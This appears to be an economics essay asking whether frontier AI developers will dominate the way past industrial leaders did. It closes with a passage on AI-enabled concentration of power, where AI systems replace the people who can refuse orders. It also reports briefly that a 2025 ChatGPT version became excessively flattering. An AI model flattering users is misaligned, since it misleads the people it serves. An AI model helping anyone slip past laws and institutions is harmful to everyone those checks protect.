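The Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company (A&P) grew from 650 stores in 1914 to 15,700 in 1930, according to Ellickson's *The Evolution of the Supermarket Industry* (2011). It ran its own factories, warehouses and trucks, and chains like it charged 4.5 to 14 percent less than independent grocers. But it never came close to a national monopoly. A&P said in a 1949 newspaper advertisement that its share of the country's food business was 11.6 percent in 1933.

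In 1930 Michael Cullen, an employee of the rival chain Kroger, proposed self-service stores five to ten times the usual size, in cheap buildings on the edge of town. Kroger wasn't interested, so he opened them himself. These early supermarkets charged about 13 percent less than the chains. Their savings came from the size of each store rather than the number of stores, so a small company could match A&P's costs. The big chains hesitated to open supermarkets because these would take sales from their own shops nearby.

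A&P did adapt, and by 1940 it had halved its number of stores and increased its sales, according to Groceteria's *A Quick History of the Supermarket*. LittleSis' *A&P* cites a report that in 1950 the company still took 10 cents of every dollar Americans spent on food. It adapted much worse when customers moved to the suburbs. Younger chains built spacious suburban stores with free parking, while A&P kept aging city stores and, by the 1970s, had the highest labor costs in the industry. In Ellickson's figures, national chains' share of grocery sales fell from 21 percent in 1958 to 12 percent in 1982, while local chains' share rose from 11 to 20 percent.

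Antitrust law probably played a small part in A&P's decline. In 1946 a federal judge found the company and its owners guilty of conspiring to break the Sherman Act. Levinson (2011), in *Monopoly in Chains*, calls the ruling one of the strangest in American antitrust history. A&P paid $175,000 in fines, and the government then sued to break it up, as Time's *Seven Out of One* reported. The suit ended with A&P closing only part of a brokerage business. The cases may have distracted its managers, but its market share was not much lower in 1950 than in 1933.

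### Kodak and Nokia

Kodak dominated photographic film for far longer. The Cato Institute cites figures that put Kodak's share of American-made film at 96 percent up to 1920 and its share of the American film market at 90 percent in 1976. Fujifilm took some of this business in the 1990s by cutting prices, but digital cameras destroyed most of it. Kodak engineer Steve Sasson had built the first digital camera in 1975. Kodak spent decades on digital research and used the results mainly for expensive niche products. It made its big push into the mass market in 2001, a year after sales of film cameras peaked, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

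Moving to digital cameras earlier might not have saved Kodak. It earned its money from film and processing, which digital cameras don't need. Phones then replaced digital cameras, whose worldwide shipments peaked in 2010 and fell by about 80 percent within the decade. Even if Kodak had won the digital camera market, it could soon have lost most of that business.

Nokia sold about 430 million phones in 2007, around 40 percent of the world total. In January 2008, the German magazine Der Spiegel argued that this volume lowered Nokia's costs and paid for research that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Klepper explains how large firms pull ahead in a similar way, but the advantage didn't protect Nokia once buyers began to choose phones for their software. Nokia's strength was in hardware, and its touchscreen prototypes didn't make up for weaker apps. According to Cato, Nokia's share of sales fell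 from 38.6 percent at the end of 2009 to 8.2 percent in early 2012. These are almost certainly shares of smartphone sales, since Cato's figure for Apple in 2009 is 16 percent. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

### Why able companies miss the next technology

The best-known explanation of why leading firms lose their position comes from Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He studied disk drives because their product generations pass so quickly. Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) summarizes the usual story. An entrant offers a product that is worse by ordinary standards and appeals only to a niche. The leader's customers reject it, so the leader has little reason to invest in it. The product then improves until those customers want it, by which time the entrant is years ahead. In this account, the leader fails because it listens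 to its customers, and each decision along the way looks sensible.

Supermarkets fit this pattern well, since the first ones were crude and cheap. The iPhone doesn't, because it cost more than Nokia's best model.

Economists have a simpler explanation, cannibalization, in which a new product takes sales from the company's old one. Suppose a new product would earn 30 a year but reduce the profits from the incumbent's old product by 20. An entrant would gain 30 and the incumbent only 10, so if the launch costs 15 a year, only the entrant launches. But if the incumbent is sure that someone else will launch the product anyway, it expects to lose the 20 whatever it does, so it has good reason to launch first. Incumbents are therefore most likely to delay while they are unsure whether a rival will launch.

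Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to separate these motives. The incumbents could innovate more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to move first, yet they moved later. Cannibalization, an ordinary profit concern, explained at least 51 percent of the delay. This leaves less of the delay for Christensen's explanation to account for in the industry he studied.

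Harvard Business Review also describes cases in which customers want much the same product as before but entrants put it together differently. Makers of aligners, machines used in chip production, lost their lead this way. Studying customers more closely would not have helped them, because the change was in how the machines were designed and made.

Leading firms can also be right to wait before adopting a new technology. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) describes research finding that old and new technologies often coexist because many customers use both. A leader that rushes into every new product would waste a lot of money on products that never replace the old ones.

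### IBM, Microsoft and assets that conflict

In the 1970s, IBM had around 70 percent of the market for mainframes, the large computers that run companies' central systems, by most estimates. It also anticipated the personal computer. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, describe how IBM's chief executive let a group in Boca Raton, Florida, build one outside the usual rules. Senior managers could normally take objections to a central committee, but anyone who objected to the PC had to travel to headquarters, perhaps the next day, to defend the objection, and nobody did so for a year.

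The group finished its design in about a year, bought key parts from outside suppliers such as Intel and Microsoft, and sold the machine through Sears and Computerland. It also published technical details so other companies could make compatible products. By 1984 the division had revenue of more than $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

IBM had difficulty running its mainframe and PC businesses together because they shared a reputation. Customers attach a reputation to the whole company, however its managers arrange the divisions. Mainframe buyers paid for reliability and carefully planned upgrades, while PC buyers wanted cheap machines quickly. When the PCjr, a home model with an awkward keyboard, sold badly in 1984, other divisions complained that it was hurting IBM's name. The sales force also resented losing commissions to Sears.

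Giving way to the old business in such a conflict can be quite rational. Let x measure how far the company's reputation has moved from what the old customers want, at 0, to what the new ones want, at 1, and suppose that

old profit = 100 × (1 − x²)

new profit = 20 × (1 − (1 − x)²)

An entrant with no old business sets x at 1 and earns 20. The incumbent's total earnings are highest when x is 1/6, with about 97 coming from the old business and 6 from the new one. If the new business also has fixed costs of 10, the entrant still earns 10, but the incumbent would do better to close its new division.

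IBM ended the PC group's independence in early 1985. New models then had to go through the central committee and reached the market later than competitors' machines and at high prices. Compaq, which made IBM-compatible PCs, was the first to use Intel's 80386 chip. IBM then introduced a proprietary design, partly so that PCs could work with mainframes, but few buyers needed that yet. In 1988 a group of clone makers agreed on their own standard instead. Bresnahan and colleagues concede that nobody can say how IBM would have done if it had kept the PC group independent, since the market was hard for everyone.

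Microsoft had a similar conflict while it was competing with Netscape. Its browser team wanted Internet Explorer on every computer, including Macs and PCs running old versions of Windows. The Windows team wanted to keep it for new versions, to give people a reason to upgrade. The deal that put AOL on the Windows desktop also hurt Microsoft's own online service, MSN. Senior managers sided with the browser team while Netscape was a threat, then put the Windows division in charge. Many of the internet specialists left, and other companies built the leading businesses in search and social networking.

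Bresnahan and colleagues chose these two cases partly because the records are good, and two cases can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also explain why the same companies sometimes succeeded in new businesses. IBM moved into software services and Microsoft into video games without much trouble, because those businesses could use the company's existing reputation and distribution without changing them.

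### Predictions of permanent monopoly

In the Cato paper, Ryan Bourne concludes from such cases that regulators should be extremely skeptical of predictions that today's technology companies will stay dominant. Commentators had thought that network effects would protect Myspace, that economies of scale would protect Nokia, and that the link between iTunes and the iPod would protect Apple's music store. In 2006 Pai-Ling Yin, a Harvard Business School professor, was asked whether new browsers would remain at a disadvantage against Internet Explorer, and answered "Game over". Explorer's share fell from nearly 88 percent in 2001 to about 3 percent in 2019.

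Bourne's cases show that these advantages don't make a leader permanent. But a regulator mostly needs to know about the next ten or twenty years, and Kodak kept at least 90 percent of the film market for most of a lifetime. Bourne offers more stories as proof that he hasn't cherry-picked, but those are also about companies that fell. A fair test would include correct predictions that a leader would stay ahead. For example, anyone who said in 2010 that no rival would soon overtake Google in search was right for at least the next decade.

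Some of the dominant firms Bourne describes lost ground to antitrust action as well as competition. Xerox's share of the photocopier market fell from nearly 100 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1978. Bourne credits smaller, cheaper machines that arrived as Xerox's patents expired, but the Federal Trade Commission had also made Xerox license its patents to rivals in 1975. Google launched its Chrome browser in 2008, while Microsoft was still under an antitrust settlement that limited how it could treat computer makers. Google then largely replaced Microsoft as the dominant browser maker, with Chrome reaching about 64 percent of the market.

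### Eclipsed or displaced

Patrick Barwise, a marketing professor at London Business School, argued around 2018 that technology leaders are almost impossible to displace in their own markets. Instead, he thinks, a bigger market grows up next to the old one under a different leader. He borrows a phrase from the analyst Ben Thompson, who says dominant technology companies can be "eclipsed but not displaced". His examples are IBM in mainframes and Microsoft and Intel in PCs.

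IBM's mainframes fit this description, since IBM kept its lead in them but the lead became much less valuable in the early 1990s as smaller computers took over more of the work. But in PCs, rivals displaced IBM within about a decade of its first model. Microsoft's record is also mixed, because Windows still leads on PCs while Internet Explorer has almost disappeared. Bourne's reading fits the IBM PC and Internet Explorer, and Barwise's fits the mainframe and Windows.

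The difference seems to be how hard it is for customers to switch. A bank that gives up its mainframe may have to rewrite decades of its own software. A buyer who chose a Compaq over an IBM PC could run the same programs, and switching browsers takes a few minutes.

Intel fits his claim less well than it did when he made it. It made well over 90 percent of server processors in 2017. Manufacturing delays then let AMD catch up, using chips that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for it, and by 2025 AMD had more than a quarter of that market. AMD's processors run the same software as Intel's, so customers could switch fairly easily. Intel also missed the larger markets for phone processors, most of which are based on designs from Arm, and for AI chips, where Nvidia took the lead.

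Barwise's claim is hard to test unless we define the market first. Nokia was displaced if the market is phones, but only eclipsed if smartphones are a separate market. Kodak can be called the leader of a film market that hardly exists. The distinction matters to customers mainly when they can't switch to the new product, as when a bank depends on a mainframe and cheap laptops do little to protect it from the mainframe supplier's market power.

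### How lists of fallen giants mislead

Quartz's *Tech monopolies that collapsed and why* describes 15 companies and identifies the decision or blind spot that ruined each one. Lists like this have the reverse of survivor bias, because they leave out the leaders that made the same mistakes and lasted. Suppose that 20 of 100 dominant companies collapse within thirty years, and that all 20 had been slow to adopt a new technology. A list of those 20 would make slowness look fatal, but if 70 of the 80 survivors were just as slow, only 22 percent of the slow companies (20 of 90) collapsed.

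Such stories also tend to exaggerate how powerful the company was. Will writes in *Is America tired of creative destruction* that A&P had 75 percent of America's grocery business in the 1950s, but its real share was probably about 10 percent. Its decline is therefore much weaker evidence that competition can topple a near-monopoly than it would be if Will's figure were right.

Caves and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing companies because they were dominant at the start. The merger wave that produced U.S. Steel also produced General Electric, National Biscuit and International Harvester, which McCraw and Reinhardt say led their industries for generations. Looking only at U.S. Steel would miss how long these other merged companies lasted.

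### What ended dominance, and how long it took

The times in this table are rough, because it is hard to say exactly when a decline began.

| Company | High point | Years in the lead before clear decline | Length of the decline | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | 67 percent of American steel, 1901 | Almost none | 30 to 35 years to half its share | Stable prices that rivals undercut, fear of antitrust |
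| A&P | 11.6 percent of American food sales, 1933 | About 35 | About 20 years | Suburban supermarkets, old stores, high labor costs |
| IBM in mainframes | About 70 percent, 1970s | About 30 | A few years; it kept the lead in a less valuable market | Smaller computers |
| IBM in PCs | Set the standard design, early 1980s | About 5 | About 5 years | Clones, conflict with the mainframe business |
| Kodak | 90 percent or more of American film, 1920 to 1976 | About 80 | 12 years to bankruptcy | Digital cameras |
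| Nokia | 40 percent of the world's phones, 2007 | About 10 | 5 years | Software and apps |
| Intel | Over 90 percent of server processors, 2017 | About 30 in PC processors | Lost about a quarter of the server market in 8 years | Manufacturing delays, a compatible rival |

Competition between similar products weakened dominant firms slowly. U.S. Steel lost about half its share over three decades. In the 1950s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made almost all the cars in America and more than half of those in the world, but their share then fell steadily as new companies entered, many of them foreign. Kay's *Size and Scale 2* attributes this to richer buyers who wanted more variety and to factories that could supply it cheaply. New kinds of product acted much faster, ruining Nokia in about five years and Kodak in twelve, though Kodak's customers had waited some eighty years for one to arrive.

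Antitrust did less direct damage than one might expect. A&P survived its conviction, and the government dropped its long case against IBM in 1982. Antitrust may have mattered more by making leaders cautious, as it did with Gary, or by opening patents to competitors, as with Xerox.

The leaders that kept their old markets, IBM in mainframes and Microsoft in Windows, had customers whose own software depended on their products. Those that fell mostly sold things people bought again every few days or years, such as groceries, film and phones, so customers could switch with each purchase. Research spending doesn't distinguish the two groups, since Kodak and Nokia both built early versions of the products that ruined them.

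## Does the AI industry have the features that concentrated earlier ones?

Disk drives, memory chips and American cars all once came from many companies and later mostly from about three. People who expect the same of AI reason by analogy, roughly like this:

1. Industries with large and rising fixed costs, or with strong learning or network effects, ended up with few firms.
2. Frontier AI has these features.
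3. The early leaders in such industries tended to last.
4. So a few of today's AI developers will dominate for a long time.

An industry can shrink to three firms, none of which was an early leader. Evidence that the AI industry will concentrate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will survive.

### Industries that looked similar but kept more firms

Industries with large fixed costs have not always ended up with a few firms. The laser industry stayed unconcentrated for more than thirty years because each kind of laser had its own customers. Goldstein and Salib also cite airlines and power plants, whose high fixed costs and low marginal costs make them look like natural monopolies, though they turned out not to be. Railroads lost much of their cost advantage when trucks arrived in the 1920s.

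In AI, work done for one group of customers mostly helps a developer win the others. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that the same model can copyedit, plan holidays and check code, so its developer can spread the cost over all these uses. In this respect AI resembles cars more than lasers. But the products aren't identical. Goldstein and Salib note that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that customers may keep paying for both. Developers also train models on particular kinds of task, and it isn't clear how much training on programming improves a model's medical advice. If it helps little, specialist developers could compete more easily.

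### What it costs to compete

Korinek and Vipra make the most careful case that the AI industry will become concentrated. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. As that cost rises, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. But the market grows too, and they thought it unclear whether the cost or the market would grow faster.

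So far revenue has kept up with the cost of entry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In the quantity-setting model, a market supports √(S/F) firms, where S is total sales and F is the cost of entry. If the cost of entry rises 3.1-fold in a year, the number of firms the market supports grows by about 14 percent if sales quadruple, but falls by about a fifth if sales only double.

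Training runs also seem to cost much less than the old trend of 3.1-fold growth a year implied. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million to train in 2023. On that trend, a comparable run would cost almost $4 billion in 2026. But IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million.

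This supports Goldstein and Salib, who argue that training costs are too small to keep competitors out. They estimate that OpenAI might spend $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to answer users' questions with it, while taking in more than $10 billion in revenue. Fixed costs create a natural monopoly only if they are large compared with the market, and a $1 billion training cost is not.

The final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends, however. Developers also pay for trial runs, failed ideas, salaries and the computing needed to serve customers. OpenAI's costs in 2025 reportedly came to $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Goldstein and Salib think developers lose money mainly because they invest so much in research and growth, not because earlier investments failed. That is probably right,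 but such spending is an endogenous sunk cost, so in Sutton's theory a larger market doesn't make room for more developers. Even a cost that looks small compared with this year's sales can keep out new firms if competitors keep raising it. This would leave several firms at the frontier, though, rather than a monopoly.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that size lowers costs. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs less than quadrupled, so those costs fell from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But some of the improvement may come from cheaper chips and better software, which smaller competitors could also get.

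Data centers are now the AI industry's largest fixed cost. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this spending is for AI.

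Developers that don't build their own data centers sign long contracts for computing. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $441 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) to $807 billion (quoted in The Indian Express). The higher figure includes agreements that are still conditional.

A newcomer can avoid most of these costs by renting chips by the hour, but only if chips are available. A large developer that reserves chips years ahead may take some that a smaller one would have rented. If its customers then buy less than it expected, it still has to pay for them, and newcomers may be able to rent the unused chips cheaply.

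### How quickly others catch up

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that no developer stays ahead for long, because better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months and because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Early estimates suggest that a model's prediction error falls roughly with the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would have an error only about 12 percent higher.

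The halving of costs alone is too slow to explain cheap imitations after six months, since a $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million to match. Goldstein and Salib's main example also took longer than six months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In late 2024, 21 months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out DeepSeek's research, but reply that OpenAI's published cost leaves out research too. They also point out that DeepSeek's model was only slightly behind OpenAI's best at the time.

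By late 2026 the followers were, if anything, closer to the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The gap is longer for some skills, including cybersecurity, where it is six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

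A three-month lead may now represent as much progress as a six-month lead did a year earlier. The research group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as it had been a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that developers haven't released. OpenAI's data show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

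Competition from open-weight models lasts only as long as someone is willing to give them away. Meta released its Llama models partly because it was behind the frontier, and Korinek and Vipra think releasing them was the only way Meta could matter in the market. Meta makes its money from advertising, so the free models cost it few sales. In 2026 it introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, as Xu, Wang and colleagues note in the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Chinese developers have largely taken over Meta's role as a supplier of open-weight models. By August 2026, outside programmers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

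Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, call open-source models an imperfect substitute for other competition. Someone who downloads a free model still needs chips and usually a cloud provider to run it, and few companies sell either.

Fast followers can reduce the number of developers at the frontier. Suppose customers pay an extra $6 billion per quarter for models better than any free one, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $1.5 billion per quarter. That revenue can support four developers. If followers then catch up sooner and the extra revenue falls to $3 billion, it can support only two, though customers benefit from the cheap models. Goldstein and Salib show convincingly that followers limit what a leader can charge for old capabilities, but this does not establish how many leaders there will be.

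### User data and customers' know-how

Network effects are the weakest part of the analogy. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Users' data could still improve the model and attract more users, and much of Narechania and Sitaraman's fear of a permanent leader depends on this feedback loop. Korinek and Vipra think the loop exists but is not the main source of progress. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that it can even favor a lagging firm if extra data soon stops helping the leader much.

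Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data practically irrelevant. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning. Engineers build an environment full of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce resource is good environments, which a company can build without any users. Training too closely on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

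Kaplan's figures support the claim about reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but their scores on a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 149. Pretraining has started to improve again since GPT-5.3, according to thezvi, so Goldstein and Salib were too quick to treat it as finished. This improvement doesn't restore the network effect, because pretraining mostly uses text that developers can collect without having many users.

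User data could still become important for work that computers can't easily simulate or check. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. Even then, they doubt that the number of users would be the limiting factor, because the developer might have to pay people to take part.

Customers learn too, and this may protect a leader more. Xu and colleagues model a company that builds its product on one developer's AI model. With use, its staff learn where the model fails and how to instruct it, and much of this knowledge is useless with another model. If adapting the product to the same developer's next model costs 4 and adapting it to a rival's costs 10, a rival with an equally good model has to charge 6 less to win the customer. In their analysis, a developer that expects strong learning charges less at first,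 so that customers build up experience that keeps them from leaving later.

The evidence for such lock-in is thin. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that benchmark leads fade within about 6 to 12 months but switching costs don't, and that companies have built Anthropic's coding tool deep into their software systems. Anthropic also reported that, by September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. They may be locked in, or they may just like the product and have found more uses for it. And Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite any switching costs OpenAI's customers faced.

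### Concentration from chips to applications

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips and other hardware, cloud computing, models, and applications. The table uses figures for 2025 and 2026, mostly from *Artificial Intelligence*. Where that study gives only a leading firm's share, squaring the share gives the lowest possible HHI.

| Layer | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
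| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100 percent | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90 percent | 8,100 |
| AI accelerator chips | One firm, 86 percent | At least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57 percent | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63 percent | 1,410 |
| Models, by number released | – | About 490 |
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | One firm, 19 percent | About 1,150 |
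| AI startups, by revenue | Two firms, 89 percent | About 4,000 |
| AI coding tools for businesses | Anthropic, 54 percent | At least 2,900 |

The figure of 490 is based on the number of models each developer released, so a little-used model adds as much to a developer's share as one with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose ten developers release ten models each, and one of them earns 91 percent of all revenue while the others earn 1 percent each. The HHI is 1,000 by releases and 8,290 by revenue. A low HHI by releases shows that many organizations can build models, but it provides almost no information about who sells them.

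In July 2026 no developer had a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and Chinese developers together had about two thirds. But OpenRouter's users probably care more than most about price and being able to switch. The data also leave out direct use of ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic raportează pentru prima dată venituri mai mari decât rivalul său OpenAI*.

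Revenue is much more concentrated. In the spring of 2026, 34 AI startups earned close to $80 billion a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of it, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. If the two firms split that share evenly, they contribute 3,960 points to the index. The count leaves out Google and other large companies, so the true index for models is lower. Still, the two firms alone would keep it above 1,800 unless the omitted companies earned at least another $39 billion from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also have to share some of their revenue with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

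Narechania and Sitaraman call cloud computing highly concentrated because three firms dominate it, but its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is below the American threshold for high concentration. Hardware is highly concentrated by any measure. Goldstein and Salib don't analyze these markets, so even if they are right about models, a chip or cloud company could end up with most of the profit.

Power over chips or cloud computing doesn't necessarily protect the leading model developers. A chip maker generally gains from having many customers who bid against each other. A cloud company with its own AI model might prefer fewer competitors, and it can be a developer's supplier, investor and rival at once. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use this dependence to strangle OpenAI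 once Microsoft had competing models.

### Who has led since 2022

Entering early was an advantage in past industries, but usually not a decisive one. About nine in ten American tire makers that entered by 1911 never became leading producers.

OpenAI overtook Google, which in 2017 had looked like the company most likely to monopolize AI. Google's researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computers than any startup. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products based on OpenAI's models took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7 percent, according to Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic was too small to list separately.

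OpenAI's technical lead disappeared within about a year. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI was still first, but only 16 points ahead of Google. On this scale, the chance that users prefer the higher-rated model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

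so OpenAI's model would win about 52 percent of the time. Anthropic had briefly been first that March. Third place went to xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only 17 months earlier.

OpenAI's lead in revenue lasted longer. Its revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, largely because of its coding tools. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, while OpenAI was bringing in about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's lead possibly fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI.

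Some companies fell behind. Inflection AI was among the best-funded startups until March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Meta ranked fifth on the leaderboard in September 2024, but Goldstein and Salib now count it among the followers. Google also fell behind for a time but recovered.

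These changes make it hard to argue that any one developer has an unassailable lead, but they are weaker evidence against a lasting group of leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all building large language models before ChatGPT was released, and as with Japanese photocopiers, the lead has passed between companies that customers already knew. xAI and DeepSeek show that a newcomer can get close to the leaders within two years, though neither had reached the revenue of the top two by late 2026. Four years is too short to judge whether the same group will stay ahead, since large swings in market share are normal in a new industry.

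### Has a shakeout begun?

AI hasn't had a shakeout yet. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over about three years, the number of developers with a model that no other model beat on both quality and price rose from two to eight. AI therefore resembles American carmaking before 1909, when the number of producers was still rising. The deals for Inflection, Adept and Character.ai could be an early sign that this is changing, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason for them.

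In Beraja and Buera's model, small firms hold on in the hope of becoming large, so the number of firms stays high until shortly before it collapses. The same could happen in AI, but startups can hold on only while investors cover their losses. Among 34 AI startups, Anthropic and OpenAI took so much of the revenue that the other 32 shared only about $9 billion.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reported that investors were becoming more nervous in October 2026 about the debt behind the AI boom, and that other companies were delaying their stock market listings. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

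Anthropic isn't an obvious candidate for failure. The $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, was mostly an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Its operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million. In the third quarter it reported an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some costs, of 11 percent of revenue. Developers with similar ambitions but much lower sales are in greater danger.

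Slower growth would put more pressure on them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Its target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 implies revenue roughly doubling each year. If the whole market doubled each year while the cost of staying at the frontier tripled, the number of developers the market could support would fall by about a fifth annually.

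The clearest evidence of a shakeout would be a fall in the number of developers for a year or more while AI use kept growing. If use fell too, it would be an ordinary slump. A company like Inflection would have to count as an exit even if it still exists on paper. Other signs would be that no new developer reaches the frontier for several years, the latest entrants leave first, and the lag of open-weight models grows from three months towards a year.

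If many AI developers left the market, prices would show whether the remaining ones had gained market power. According to the OECD, the price of using a language model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents process much more text per task. If model prices stopped falling after the developers left, while computing kept getting cheaper, the remaining companies would probably be keeping the savings.

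## Powers that earlier companies did not have

Standard Oil, A&P and Kodak needed thousands of people to do what their managers asked. Their revenue was small compared with the world economy, and governments could regulate them, take them over or break them up. If a leading AI developer escaped these limits, the history of earlier companies would be a poor guide to its future.

AI developers are still small relative to the world economy. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, which would now be about $1.2 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). At that rate, they would take in about $108 billion a year, or 0.09 percent of world output. The total is rough because the two companies count sales through cloud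 providers differently.

However, both companies grew by nearly half in that quarter. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier developers' revenue was growing eightfold a year at one point in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing by half every quarter, their combined revenue would pass 1 percent of world output in about a year and a half. Anthropic itself expects much slower growth, with a 2028 revenue target of less than 0.2 percent of world output.

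### A company with its own army

The English East India Company had powers that normally belong to states. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its soldiers won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

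The British state took the company over in steps. In 1772, two years after a famine that killed millions in Bengal, the company ran short of money and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate how it governed. From 1784 a board of ministers could overrule its directors on political and military matters. Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. In 1857 most of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territory and troops.

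So even a company with an army depended on soldiers who could refuse orders and on a charter that Parliament could change. But Crown rule came only a century after Plassey. The government had reasons to go slowly, since many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and for some years it had paid the Treasury £400,000 annually. The takeover also transferred power to the Crown without giving Indians much more say. The case is weak evidence about competition because the company's monopoly came from its charter.

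### Replacing the people who could refuse

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could free powerful people from such limits. Her argument has three premises:

1. AI systems replace most of the workers and soldiers whose cooperation powerful people now need.
2. One developer gets far ahead of the others by using AI to improve its AI.
3. Laws, elections and rival institutions fail to restrain whoever controls the best systems.

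Hadshar thinks this is far from certain, but likely enough to be one of the world's most pressing problems. Power could concentrate to some degree even without a dominant developer, because automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital.

A general who attempts a coup has to persuade many soldiers, each of whom will probably join only if he expects others to. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, since productive workers pay more tax. If AI systems did the fighting and the work, and AI companies paid most of the taxes, these protections would weaken.

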